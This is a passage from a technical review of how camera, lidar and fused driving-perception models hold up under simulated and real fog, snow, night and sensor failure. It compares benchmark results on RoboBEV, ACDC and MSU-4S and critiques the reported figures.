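Depth-free models skip this step. DETR3D starts from learned guesses about where objects are in 3D space, projects each guess into the camera images and collects the features at those pixels. BEVFormer does much the same for every cell of the map.

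All these designs need consistent input from all the cameras. When a truck appears partly in each of two adjacent images, both parts must be placed correctly on the map. If one camera is rotated 1° from its assumed angle, its part of the truck lands 0.7 m off at a distance of 40 m. If a camera fails completely, most of its sector receives no new features.

Many models also keep the map from earlier frames, shift it to account for the car's movement and merge it with the new one. This memory can compensate for a short failure, but it can also carry errors forward. When Xie and colleagues fed BEVFormer a run of corrupted frames, its map drifted further from the clean version over time, but stayed closer to it than a map built without memory.

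### What made camera-only models more robust

Xie and colleagues tested 30 camera-only models and concluded that depth-free designs are more robust to corruption. PETR (depth-free) and BEVDet (depth-based) are fairly comparable, because the versions compared here had similar clean scores (36.7 and 37.7 NDS) and neither was pretrained on driving images. PETR kept 61% of its score under corruption and BEVDet kept 52%. In snow, PETR kept 39% and BEVDet kept 17%.

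The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because PETR received images with four times as many pixels. Xie and colleagues provide better evidence by directly checking the distance estimates of BEVDepth, another depth-based model. The estimates were worst in snow and darkness, which also lowered the model's detection score the most.

Pretraining helped against some corruptions. Xie and colleagues trained one BEVDet model from its usual starting point and another from the weights of FCOS3D, a network that already detects 3D boxes in single images. The pretrained model scored slightly lower on clean data (37.8 NDS against 38.8) but kept more of its score under motion blur (69% against 58%) and in darkness (37% against 29%). It did worse in fog and no better with missing cameras or frames. Another kind of pretraining, in which the network learns to fill in hidden parts of the input, helped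 in those cases, raising PETR's score with missing cameras from 23.5 to 27.6.

SOLOFusion, a depth-based model, has the lowest mCE, at 93%, and scores 53.8 NDS on clean data. It combines detailed recent frames with a memory of 16 frames. With missing cameras it kept 71% of its score, while versions that used only the recent frames or only the longer memory kept 65%. A good memory can therefore make up for much of the weakness of depth estimates, but not in snow, where SOLOFusion kept only 26%.

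### Motion blur with cameras, lidar or both

BEVFusion, a detector that merges camera and lidar features in one bird's-eye-view map, shows most clearly what each sensor contributes. Xie and colleagues tested three versions of it, corrupting only the images (scores in NDS):

| Version of BEVFusion | Clean | Motion blur | Darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 41.2 | 27.9 | 10.8 |
| Lidar only | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
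| Both | 71.4 | 69.8 | 67.9 |

Motion blur lowers the camera-only detector's score by a third but barely affects the fused detector, because the fused detector also uses lidar. Adding cameras to lidar raises the score by 2.1 points on clean data and by 0.5 points when the images are blurred. In darkness, the fused detector scores lower than the lidar-only detector, so the dark images introduce errors.

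The dependence on lidar is even clearer when a sensor fails. Blacking out all images lowered the fused BEVFusion's mAP from 68.5 to 62.5, while limiting lidar points to a 90-degree sector ahead lowered it to 7.9. A BEVFusion trained on cameras alone reaches 35.6, so the images contain plenty of information that the fused version never learned to use without lidar. NDS understates the loss from limited lidar, falling only from 71.4 to 33.4, because missed objects lower only the half of the score that comes from mAP.

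Dong and colleagues' benchmark allows a wider comparison. Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, list results on it for their own detector and eight older ones, taking the older figures from *RoboFusion* (2024). All scores here are mAP:

| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Motion blur (images) | Position noise (lidar) | Snow (both sensors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | lidar | 27.7 | – | 3.9 | 27.6 |
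| CenterPoint | lidar | 59.3 | – | 11.0 | 55.9 |
| DETR3D | cameras | 34.7 | 11.1 | – | 5.1 |
| BEVFormer | cameras | 41.7 | 19.8 | – | 5.7 |
| FUTR3D | both | 64.2 | 56.0 | 31.9 | 52.7 |
| TransFusion | both | 66.4 | 64.4 | 9.0 | 63.3 |
| BEVFusion | both | 68.5 | 64.7 | 27.6 | 62.8 |
| RoboFusion | both | 69.9 | 67.2 | 41.9 | 67.1 |
| MambaFusion | both | 74.9 | 73.8 | 51.0 | 65.2 |

PointPillars has the lowest clean score but loses almost none of it in snow. BEVFormer's clean score is 14 points higher, but snow reduces it by 86%. Under motion blur, the two camera-only detectors keep 32% and 48% of their clean scores, while the fused detectors keep between 87% and 99%.

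Dong and colleagues found that corruptions related to motion did the most damage overall. For fused detectors, errors in the car's estimated position matter more than image blur. A lidar takes its measurements one after another while the car moves, so at 15 m/s the car travels 0.75 m during a 50 ms scan. Software corrects for this using the car's estimated position, and the "position noise" column shows the effect of small errors in that estimate. TransFusion loses 2 points to blurred images and 57 to position noise.

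The snow results are harder to trust, because CenterPoint loses only 3.4 points, whereas the survey by Zhang and colleagues gave snow its worst rating for lidar. The simulated snow may affect lidar less than real snow does, in which case the fused detectors' good scores in snow overstate their robustness. Dong and colleagues report that their simulated weather gives results consistent with real bad weather, but acknowledge that a gap remains.

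### Three approaches from 2026

MambaFusion, from a team at Qualcomm, tries to decide for every cell of the map how far to rely on each sensor. It estimates an error variance for the camera features C and the lidar features L, and combines them as

fused = (g·C/σ_C² + (1 − g)·L/σ_L²) / (g/σ_C² + (1 − g)/σ_L²).

The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and depends on, for example, how many laser points fall in the cell and how far away the cell is. With g = 0.5 and a camera variance four times the lidar variance, the camera features get a weight of 20%. During training, the team also removed one sensor at random in some examples so the detector would learn to work without it. This seems to have helped a great deal, since MambaFusion keeps 85% of its mAP with no cameras and 67% with no lidar.

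Across the 21 corruptions in Narayanan and colleagues' table, MambaFusion averages 68.5 mAP and RoboFusion 63.9. Both lose about 8.6% of their clean scores, so MambaFusion leads because its clean score is higher. In snow, MambaFusion loses 9.7 points and falls behind RoboFusion, which loses 2.8. Narayanan and colleagues explain that snow degrades both sensors, which limits what fusion can do. The formula fits this explanation, because doubling both variances leaves the weights unchanged. But TransFusion loses only 3.1 points in the same snow, so something else about MambaFusion must also make it vulnerable.

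In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead add a module to an existing detector to predict the current map from the previous one and the car's movement. The module then takes from the new images whatever is consistent with the prediction. They trained it on fog, excess brightness, missing frames and two adversarial attacks, then tested it on snow, darkness, noise, missing cameras and another attack, all absent from training.

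BEVFormer, which scores 51.8 NDS on clean data, fell to 30.2 in snow and 26.7 in darkness. With the module, it scored 53.3 on clean data, 50.9 in snow and 51.3 in darkness. Most remedies do much worse on unseen corruptions. The module only slows BEVFormer from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second.

Some of the scores are suspiciously good, however. BEVFusion with the module scored higher in snow (71.9) than on clean data (71.7), although snowy images can't contain more information than clean ones. The baseline may also be unusually fragile, since BEVFusion without the module lost 18 points in darkness here but only 3.5 in RoboBEV.

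SimpleBEV is a model that marks the map cells occupied by vehicles. With the module, its IoU was 55.9 on clean data and between 33.7 and 33.8 under all seven natural corruptions. Such uniform scores under corruption suggest that the output depends mostly on the predicted map and only slightly on the damaged images. Results on the corruptions used in training are consistent with this, since the prediction alone reached 30.1 and adding the current images raised this only to 32.8.

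Prediction works well while a scene changes smoothly. In a test on Lift-Splat-Shoot with 50 corrupted frames in a row, the IoU fell by no more than 2% of its value. But a car that has only just come into view appears in no earlier frame, so it can't be predicted, as Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge. An average over all vehicles doesn't show how often the detector misses such cars.

Another approach takes image features from a visual foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data. RoboFusion used Segment Anything, which was trained on 11 million images to outline objects. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) develops RoboFusion into RoboDistill, in which the image network also helps train the lidar network. RoboDistill scores 70.5 mAP on clean nuScenes data, 69.0 with Dong and colleagues' snow corruption and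 68.9 under motion blur, slightly above RoboFusion on all three.

RoboDistill's image network was pretrained on the benchmark's corruption types, so these scores do not show how the detector would perform in unfamiliar conditions. On KITTI-C, RoboDistill scores 88.1 AP for cars on clean data. In simulated rain, it scores 86.8 with this pretraining and 56.8 with the original Segment Anything weights.

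Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern with CLIP, a foundation model trained on images and their captions. They first trained a new BEVDet detection head on CLIP's fixed features, then trained everything together. The clean score rose from 35.0 to 37.1 NDS, and the share kept under corruption rose from 59% to 61%. Training the ordinary BEVDet on the test corruptions raised that share to 82% but lowered the clean score by 1.7 points. Xie and colleagues advise against such training when using RoboBEV to compare models, and ImageNet-C has the same rule.

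Training on simulated corruptions modestly improves detection in real darkness. An FCOS3D model trained only on daytime images scored 38.7 NDS by day and 8.5 on real night images. Adding simulated corruptions to the training data raised the night score to 12.5.

### Corrupting both sensors at once

Many of the good results for fused detectors come from tests that leave one sensor untouched. RoboBEV omits fog and snow from its fusion tests because they would also affect the lidar. This makes the cameras' contribution easier to see, but a detector that copes with blurred images by relying on clean lidar points may have no reliable input when weather degrades both sensors.

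Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, tested this directly. They combined RoboBEV's image corruptions with Robo3D's lidar corruptions and applied them separately and together, always to detectors trained on clean data. BEVFusion, with a clean score of 68.5 mAP, did as follows at the heaviest level:

| Corruption | Lidar only | Cameras only | Both | Loss with both | Sum of separate losses |
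|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 63.3 | 65.9 | 58.9 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Snow | 64.8 | 63.0 | 56.4 | 12.1 | 9.2 |
| Motion blur | 57.6 | 64.2 | 50.8 | 17.7 | 15.2 |

In all three cases, the joint loss is larger than the two separate losses added together. Adding up the results of single-sensor tests therefore underestimates the damage. The detector's design also matters more when both sensors are corrupted. FUTR3D and TransFusion have almost the same score on clean data (67.4 and 67.3), but when snow corrupts both sensors, FUTR3D falls to 32.5 and TransFusion to 55.9.

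Ding and colleagues' own detector separates the features that both sensors can supply, such as an object's position and size, from those that only one can supply. Three branches process the camera features, the lidar features and the two combined, and a small network weights each branch according to the input. The detector scores 69.5 on clean data, 63.9 in joint fog, 58.4 in joint snow and 52.8 with joint motion blur. It beats BEVFusion by 5 points in fog but by only 2 points in snow and blur.

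In the joint tests, Ding and colleagues give both sensors the same severity level, but RoboBEV and Robo3D defined their levels independently, so "heavy" fog in the images may not be as thick as "heavy" fog in the laser data. The simulated lidar motion blur is also crude, because it shifts every point at random, whereas a real bump in the road moves neighbouring points together.

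## Real fog, night, rain and snow in the ACDC dataset

Only labelled photographs of real fog and snow can show whether artificial versions are good substitutes. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) provides 4,006 labelled photographs, divided almost equally between fog, night, rain and snow. Each comes with a second photograph of about the same place in good conditions. The dataset has become a common test for pixel labelling in bad weather. All scores in this section are mIoU unless stated otherwise.

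### Recording and labelling the images

The group filmed for several days in Switzerland, mostly in urban areas, with an action camera. Each drive covered only one of the four conditions. The foggy drives, for example, took place by day without rain or snow. The group also drove every route by day in clear weather with no snow on the ground. Software then used the GPS tracks of the two drives to pair each frame taken in fog, rain or snow or at night with one taken in clear daytime conditions.

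Sakaridis and colleagues kept only stretches where the condition was intense, so ACDC is a deliberately hard test, not a sample of ordinary winter driving. It has no snowy nights. Its snow images may show falling snow, snow on the ground or both, so they mix natural corruption with seasonal shift.

Annotators couldn't always tell what a pixel in a bad-weather image showed, so they worked in two stages. They first labelled only what they could recognise with certainty. They then used the clear photograph and the original video to fill in gaps and correct mistakes. For example, they could label a patch of snow they had left blank as "road" because the clear photograph showed the road there. Pixels that were still unclear don't count in the scoring. The work took 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours in total. ACDC uses the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so researchers can test a Cityscapes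 model on it without changing the model.

A model therefore loses points for some pixels that people could not identify from the image alone. The dataset marks as "invalid" every pixel whose label changed between the two stages, and Sakaridis and colleagues devised a score that rewards a model for reporting low confidence on those pixels and high confidence elsewhere. They tested the score on DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation network, after training the network on ACDC. With full confidence everywhere, the network scored 59.2 at night and 70.5 in snow. Perfect knowledge of the invalid pixels raised the night score to 67.1 but the snow score only to 72.0. With the network's own confidence values, the score over all conditions was 67.8, lower than the 70.0 it got with full confidence everywhere. This is a concern for the adaptation methods described below, many of which use a model's confidence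 to choose what it learns from.

### How models trained on Cityscapes score

HRNet, one of the strongest networks in the original tests, scored 80.4 on Cityscapes and 35.3 on ACDC. RefineNet, an older design, scored higher on ACDC, at 43.7. The table lists both networks' scores by condition, along with a result from October 2026 and HRNet's scores after training on ACDC's labels.

| Model | Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
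|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet (2021 test) | Cityscapes | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
| HRNet (2021 test) | Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| SIFR (2026) | Cityscapes | 83.7 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| HRNet (2021 test) | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

When trained with ACDC labels, HRNet scored 75.0 overall, regaining about 40 of the 45 points it had lost. The images evidently contain most of the information a network needs. In the BDD100K experiment with day and night images, better-suited training data regained only about 2 of 7 lost points. Training HRNet on Cityscapes and ACDC together did not lower its score in good weather, with 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC.

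Weather explains only part of the 45-point drop, because ACDC was also recorded with a different camera and on different streets from Cityscapes. The labels released in 2021 cover only the bad-weather images, so nobody could score a model on the clear Swiss photographs and subtract the effect of the new camera and location.

Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) introduce SIFR in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*. It uses foundation-model features from CLIP and DINOv2, a large network pretrained on unlabelled photographs. Both stay fixed, and only the added layers are trained on Cityscapes. SIFR beats the HRNet trained on ACDC in fog, but is slightly behind it in rain and snow and 7 points behind at night.

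The features probably account for most of this progress. SIFR's additions filter them by spatial frequency, on the theory that changes in weather and light mostly affect the slowly varying part of an image. These additions raised the average score by only 2.2 points in tests on BDD100K and another street dataset. The large photo collections used to train CLIP and DINOv2 may well include foggy and snowy streets, so "trained on Cityscapes" is also weaker evidence than it used to be that a model has never seen such conditions.

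An experiment in *Rein++* (2025) suggests that training on clear images can damage such features. A segmentation model with a frozen DINOv2 scored 71.5 on the ACDC validation images, but retraining all of DINOv2 on Cityscapes lowered the score to 68.9. With CLIP, however, full retraining scored higher than freezing (63.2 against 56.0), so freezing the foundation model is not always better.

The best night score is in doubt because *Rein++* reports 70.6 for a model trained only on Cityscapes, while Bai and colleagues list 55.9 for the original version of the same method. Not all recent models come close to these results. The model in *FRIEREN* (2025) scored 20 points lower on ACDC (61.9) than on Cityscapes (81.9).

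Sakaridis and colleagues also trained a separate DeepLabv3+ for each condition and compared the scores for individual classes. Road and sidewalk scored lowest in snow (91.9 and 70.9), probably because snow makes them look alike. People scored lowest in fog (53.5, against 78.2 in snow), which the researchers attribute to the low contrast of small, distant figures. The networks trained on fog, rain or snow scored between 38 and 46 at night, while the one trained at night scored between 50 and 59 in the other conditions. Training at night therefore seems to transfer better to the other conditions than training in those conditions transfers to night.

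### Whether artificial corruptions predict real performance

If scores on Cityscapes-C, the artificially corrupted copy of Cityscapes, predicted scores on ACDC, researchers could avoid the filming and the 13,000 hours of work. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this on segmentation models ranging from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023). They trained every model on Cityscapes, scored it on ACDC and on the 15 corruptions at severity 3, and computed the correlation between the two sets of scores across models.

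The mean score over all corruptions correlated with the ACDC score at 0.759. A model's worst score on any single corruption was a slightly better predictor. Correlations for individual conditions varied widely, from 0.867 between artificial and real snow to 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between the brightness corruption and real night.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers "do not need to go into the wild" to capture such images. Their data support only the more careful claim they make elsewhere in the paper, that artificial corruptions are suitable for "relative analysis", meaning comparisons between models, but are not reliable for every condition.

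A correlation describes how well the models' scores on one test line up with their scores on the other. It stays the same if every real score drops by 20 points or halves, so even a perfect correlation would not reveal what score to expect on the road. SegFormer-B5, a transformer model that Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-Aware Test-Time Segmentation for Continual Domain Shifts*, tested on both datasets after training on Cityscapes, illustrates the difference:

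| Artificial corruption and real condition | Artificial score | Real score | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and snow | 38.6 | 57.8 | 0.867 |
| Fog and fog | 67.3 | 69.1 | 0.349 |
| Brightness and night | 75.7 | 40.3 | 0.270 |

The artificial score for snow is 19 points too low even though snow has the best correlation, while the two scores for fog nearly agree despite a poor correlation. Lee and colleagues may have used a different severity level from Agnihotri and colleagues. This is part of the difficulty, because a tester can raise or lower the artificial score by changing the severity, and needs real images to know which level is right.

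The correlation of 0.759 may also be weak evidence about robustness to weather. Better models tend to score higher on every test, and the models compared, which date from 2015 to 2023, range from very weak to very good. If the score on clean images correlated at 0.87 with both the artificial and the real score, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.87², or about 0.76, between them, even if resistance to artificial corruption had no separate connection with resistance to real weather. Agnihotri and colleagues do not correct for the clean score. A fairer test would compare models that are equally good on clean images.

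Two of the results fit this suspicion. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog (0.680) much better than artificial fog did, although it consists of pictures of ice crystals laid over the street scene. Artificial snow leaves the road surface bare, whereas many ACDC images show snow on the ground, so the high correlation for snow can't come from a shared difficulty with white roads. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter rather than darker.

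The average score on artificial corruptions can be misleading even for ranking models. *Rein++* compares its own model with an older one, HGFormer, on the ACDC test images and on 16 artificial corruptions at severity 5. The newer model scores 77.6 on the real images and HGFormer 67.2, but their averages on the artificial corruptions are 60.0 and 59.4. The artificial gap is so small because the newer model handles heavy noise badly, scoring 6.2 under Gaussian noise against HGFormer's 27.2. Leaving out the four noise types would widen that gap from 0.6 to about 5 points. One pair of models can't overturn a correlation across many, but the exception matters in practice because engineers usually have to choose between two models.

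Artificial corruptions are still useful for finding weaknesses, such as the collapse under noise, which ACDC would not have exposed. But they are a poor basis even for choosing a model to use in fog or at night.

### Learning from unlabelled bad-weather images

Filming in bad weather takes much less work than labelling the images, so domain adaptation trains on labelled clear images and unlabelled bad-weather images together. Sakaridis and colleagues tried eight such methods in 2021, and six did worse on ACDC than the model they all started from, which scored 38.0. The best method, which alters the clear images to look more like the bad-weather ones, reached 45.7. Training the same network on 100 labelled ACDC images gave 47.1. Labelling those images took about 330 hours, by the group's own figure.

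Most later methods use self-training. A copy of the model, called the teacher, labels the bad-weather images, and the model being trained, the student, learns from these pseudo-labels as if a person had made them. The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly:

θ_teacher ← m · θ_teacher + (1 − m) · θ_student,

with m close to 1, for example 0.999. A single bad image then has little effect on the teacher. The student usually sees a harder version of the image, with parts hidden or mixed with other images, so it can't simply copy the teacher's answer.

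This worked far better. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, report scores of 55.4 for DAFormer (an early method of this type), 70.4 for its successor MIC and 75.7 for their own method on the ACDC test images. Part of their gain over MIC comes from newer foundation-model features.

ICM is designed to reduce confusion between snowy roads and snowy sidewalks. It divides an image into 64 patches and works on background classes such as road, sidewalk and sky. Where the teacher model has low confidence in a patch of sidewalk, ICM pastes in pixels from a high-confidence sidewalk patch in the same image. The student model is trained to give the same labels before and after the change, which should teach it to recognize sidewalk even when the surface looks different. Adding ICM to DAFormer raised the validation score from 62.6 to 64.5, averaged over three runs. Pasting between different classes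 lowered it to 60.5.

The method depends on the teacher initially predicting roughly the right class. Li and colleagues suspect that it helps less on very dark nights, when the teacher confuses sky with trees, and they attribute most of their gain on ACDC to fog and snow.

They call 75.7 the best result so far, but *Rein++* had already reported 78.4 in August 2025. It keeps the foundation model fixed, trains a small add-on and uses Segment Anything to improve the outlines in the pseudo-labels. It is unclear how much of the 78.4 is due to adaptation. The version without any ACDC images scores 77.6 on the test set, less than a point lower, but the reported gain on the validation images is about 5 points. The weaker model in *FRIEREN* gained 4.2 points, from 61.9 to 66.1.

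Training on labels remains a good option where computing power is limited. *LiDSeg* (2026) describes a small network that scored 75.1, matching the much heavier HRNet, after training on artificial weather and then on ACDC's labels. Night was again its hardest condition.

Training a model on new conditions can worsen its performance on the old ones. In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions*, Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker (2025) trained a network on Cityscapes and then on ACDC alone. Its Cityscapes score fell from 61.5 to 41.6. Training on both datasets at once gave 62.0 on Cityscapes and 61.4 on ACDC, so anyone who still has the old data can avoid the loss.

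Muralidhara and colleagues keep a separate segmentation model for each condition. They also train a very small network for each condition to reproduce its images, and use the segmentation model for the condition whose network best reproduces the new image. This method chose correctly every time between Cityscapes and ACDC. That result may overstate its ability to recognise weather, because the two datasets come from different cameras and the small networks may be recognising the camera instead. On the simulated SHIFT dataset, where all conditions come from the same virtual world, the method chose correctly among clear days, night, rain, fog and overcast skies 77% of the time.

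### Adapting while the car drives

Domain adaptation happens before use, so engineers need images of the expected conditions in advance. Test-time adaptation updates the model during use on the images it receives, without labels and usually without the original training data. The model predicts labels for each image in turn, called pseudo-labels, and learns from them. If it labels a snowy sidewalk as road and learns from that mistake, it becomes more likely to repeat it, and errors can build up over a drive.

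Lee and colleagues tested models on the ACDC conditions in the order fog, night, rain, snow, going through the sequence three times. TENT, an early method, adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident. DePT instead learns small additional inputs, called prompts. The table gives the scores from the third round.

| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.1 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 57.8 |
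| TENT | 67.5 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 55.0 |
| DePT | 66.4 | 38.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Lee and colleagues | 75.4 | 44.4 | 67.3 | 65.3 |

Both older methods finished with lower scores than the model that never adapted. DePT was ahead in fog in the first round, with 71.0, so a short test would have made it look helpful.

Lee and colleagues use a teacher and a student, and they are more selective about pseudo-labels. The teacher labels the image as it stands and also 14 altered copies, flipped or resized. Where the model is confident enough about a pixel, the method keeps the direct label. Elsewhere it takes the average over the copies. The confidence required depends on the class and the image:

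τ_c = 0.9 · 0.99 + 0.1 · φ_c,

where φ_c is a high value from the range of confidences that the teacher has for class c in this image. If φ_c is 0.70 for sidewalk, the threshold is 0.96; if it is 0.99 for road, the threshold stays at 0.99. Classes with persistently low confidence also get more weight in training. Averaged over all rounds and conditions, the score rose from 56.7 to 62.9.

Night scores improved least, by about 4 points, compared with 6 to 8 in the other conditions. The later rounds also repeat the same conditions, which is easier for a model that keeps learning than driving through new ones. SHIFT tests the method differently, using simulated sequences that change gradually from day to night or from clear weather to fog or rain. On these sequences, the method raised another network's score only from 49.4 to 51.3. When the weather changed from clear to fog, the gain was 1 point,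 and TENT again made the results worse.

Labelling 14 extra copies of every image and then updating the model takes a lot of computation, which Lee and colleagues name as the main limitation. They tried updating only a small set of added weights, but this lowered the score.

### Real weather images, simulated weather or denoising

*Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions* (Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues, 2024) compares three simpler options for box detectors: training on real images from all kinds of weather, training on clear images with simulated weather, and leaving the detector alone but cleaning up the images before detection. Gupta and colleagues trained YOLOv5, a fast detector, to find vehicles and people in BDD100K images, and tested it on DAWN, a collection of photographs taken in severe weather. The scores here are mean average precision (mAP).

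| Training images | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and cloudy only | 51.9 | 50.6 | 48.7 |
| With real fog, rain and snow | 52.3 | 47.4 | 50.9 |
| With computed weather effects | 51.5 | 50.7 | 49.6 |
| With weather from an image-generating network | 50.8 | 49.5 | 48.8 |
| With weather by style transfer | 52.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 |

The detector trained on real all-weather images scored highest in fog and snow but lowest in rain, where it was more than 3 points behind the one trained on clear images alone. Averaged over the three conditions, style transfer scored highest (51.0), and real all-weather images (50.2) scored slightly below clear images alone (50.4). Gupta and colleagues conclude that real all-weather images worked best, but most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

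The weak result may be because BDD100K has little fog and only mild rain, which makes it a poor test of how much images of severe weather could help. HRNet's 40-point gain from ACDC's labels suggests that such images could help much more, although that was a different task and part of the gain came from adapting to a new camera.

The evidence against denoising is clearer. Gupta and colleagues applied 17 published filters for removing fog, rain or snow and passed the results to a detector trained on clear images. Fifteen filters lowered the mAP, including all seven for rain, and one fog filter cut it from 50.6 to 27.3. The other two raised it by 0.2 points in fog and 0.5 in snow. Many of the filtered images looked better, but the filters may have added false detail, and the detector had not been trained on filtered images. Gupta and colleagues therefore suggest training the filter and detector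 together, so that the filter learns to preserve the features that detection depends on.

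## The same roads in four seasons in the MSU-4S dataset

Datasets recorded in snow usually differ from fair-weather ones in more than the weather. According to *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), a lidar detector trained on KITTI's clear German roads scored 6.8 AP for cars on CADC, the Canadian snow dataset, while one trained on CADC scored 47.9. But CADC was recorded on another continent with a 32-beam lidar, while KITTI used a 64-beam one. The 41-point gap therefore combines the effects of snow, place and sensor, and these two scores are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

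Driving one route repeatedly with the same car removes most of this problem. The buildings, signs and junctions stay where they are, so the main remaining differences are the season, the weather and the traffic. Michigan State University recorded the *MSU-4S* dataset this way (Kent, Alyaqoub and colleagues, 2024), and "4S" stands for four seasons.

The MSU-4S car drove an 11.2 km loop through a wooded area, a busy main road, a crowded central district and an industrial zone around a power plant. It carried three cameras that together cover about 150° ahead, two lidars (one with 64 beams, one with 32) and six radars. The dataset has more than 100,000 frames, each tagged with the weather, the time of day and the time of year. Roadworks and driver errors sometimes changed the route. Some drives took a 14.8 km variant through a residential neighbourhood to record parked cars and large piles of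 leaves.

### Lidar detection in clear weather, rain and snow

Kent and colleagues trained the lidar detector PV-RCNN++ separately on clear, rainy and snowy recordings, and tested each version in all three conditions. The table gives the AP for vehicles at two levels of required overlap (IoU). The first three rows show scores for matching training and test conditions, and the other rows show changes in AP.

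| Trained in | Tested in | Overlap of 0.5 | Overlap of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | Clear weather | 67.99 | 54.22 |
| Rain | Rain | 70.09 | 50.55 |
| Snow | Snow | 68.15 | 54.22 |
| Clear weather | Snow | −12.49 | −18.45 |
| Snow | Clear weather | −3.86 | −3.24 |
| Clear weather | Rain | −5.55 | −10.72 |
| Rain | Clear weather | −6.50 | −3.93 |
| Rain | Snow | −7.29 | −5.16 |
| Snow | Rain | −0.21 | −0.92 |

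The detector's score drops by 12.5 points from clear weather to snow at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and by 18.5 points at 0.7. An otherwise perfect box around a 4.5 m long car can be 1.5 m too far forward and still reach an IoU of 0.5, but only 0.8 m to reach 0.7. The larger loss at 0.7 suggests that the clear-weather detector still finds some vehicles in snow but places them less accurately.

In the other direction, the loss is under 4 points. Kent and colleagues conclude that a detector trained in difficult weather seems to be more robust when the weather improves. The rain results support this only in part. At an overlap of 0.7, the loss is smaller going from rain to clear weather than from clear weather to rain, but at 0.5 it is slightly larger.

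### Camera detection in four seasons

For the cameras, the group trained YOLOv5 on four sets of images, one per season. These are the mAP results over all the object classes labelled in the images:

| Training data | Spring, rain | Summer, clear | Fall, clear | Winter, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring, rain | 40.2 | −11.1 | −13.3 | −10.4 |
| Summer, clear | −5.6 | 40.3 | −9.2 | −13.4 |
| Fall, clear | −6.2 | −7.3 | 39.4 | −6.8 |
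| Winter, snow | −9.4 | −15.3 | −19.3 | 47.3 |

The summer detector drops by 13.4 points on winter images, and the winter detector drops by 15.3 on summer images. The asymmetry in the lidar results therefore does not appear in the published changes for images.

Kent and colleagues do not state which score these changes are measured from. If it is the detector's score in its training condition, the summer detector scores 40.3 − 13.4 = 26.9 on winter images. If it is the winter detector's score on the same images, the summer detector scores 47.3 − 13.4 = 33.9. Kent and colleagues write that the clear-weather lidar model "suffers" a drop when tested in snow, which fits the first reading better.

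For lidar, the choice hardly matters when comparing clear weather with snow, because the two matching scores are almost equal at 0.5 and identical at 0.7. (Two scores of exactly 54.22 may be a coincidence or a copying error.) For the cameras it matters a great deal, because the winter detector's score on winter images is 7 points higher than the summer detector's on summer images:

| Detector and test images | If changes count from the training condition | If they count from the test condition |
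|---|---|---|
| Summer detector, summer images | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| Winter detector, summer images | 32.0 | 25.0 |
| Winter detector, winter images | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Summer detector, winter images | 26.9 | 33.9 |

On the first reading, the winter detector is 8 points behind the summer detector on summer images, while the summer detector is 20 points behind on winter images. Winter training would then transfer better than summer training, as with lidar. On the second reading, the gaps are 15 and 13 points, so winter training has no advantage. We can't tell from the camera results whether winter training transfers better until the group publishes the scores themselves.

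Both tables may also overstate the losses. Kent and colleagues do not say whether the training and test images for a given season came from different drives. If some came from the same drive, a detector could have trained on the same parked cars, in the same light, that appeared in its test images. That would raise the scores for matching seasons and make every other score look worse by comparison.

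### What the fall result shows

The change from clear summer to clear fall involves no rain, fog or snow, and Kent and colleagues judged the weather and lighting in the two sets to be similar. The summer detector's performance still changed by −9.2 points, more than two thirds of its change on snowy winter images. Fall was the hardest test season for the spring and winter detectors. The spring detector did worse on clear fall images than on snowy winter ones, whichever way one reads the table.

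The shift here is almost entirely seasonal. Kent and colleagues point to the bright fall foliage, which changes the background behind almost every object on a tree-lined road. Testing a summer-trained detector only in rain and snow would miss this kind of loss.

The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. Kent and colleagues did not compare two summer drives recorded on different days, so the 9.2 points include any loss that an ordinary change of day would cause. The fall images may also include more of the residential variant of the route, which the group drove partly to record piles of leaves. If so, some of the difference would come from the place rather than the season.

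Traffic is another possible cause. Kent and colleagues used an existing detector to estimate how many objects the whole dataset contains. Their estimates give about 15 cyclists per 1,000 vehicles in clear weather and 7 in snow, although the detector may also miss more cyclists in snow. The lidar table covers only vehicles, but the camera score averages over many classes, including several types of road sign. If there were 20 classes and the AP for one rare sign fell from 60 to 0, the mAP would fall by 3 points.

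*Ithaca365* helps with the missing comparison between ordinary days. Diaz-Ruiz, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Ithaca365*, describe 40 drives along a 15 km route in sun, cloud, rain and snow and at night. They trained a network to mark the whole road surface, including parts hidden by snow or other cars. Each weather condition had 2,295 training images, with equal numbers from each location, and the test locations were out of sight of the training locations. These are the IoU scores for road more than 30 m away:

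| Training images | Tested in sun | Tested in cloud | Tested in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 57.3 | 51.7 | 47.0 |
| Cloudy | 48.8 | 58.0 | 44.1 |
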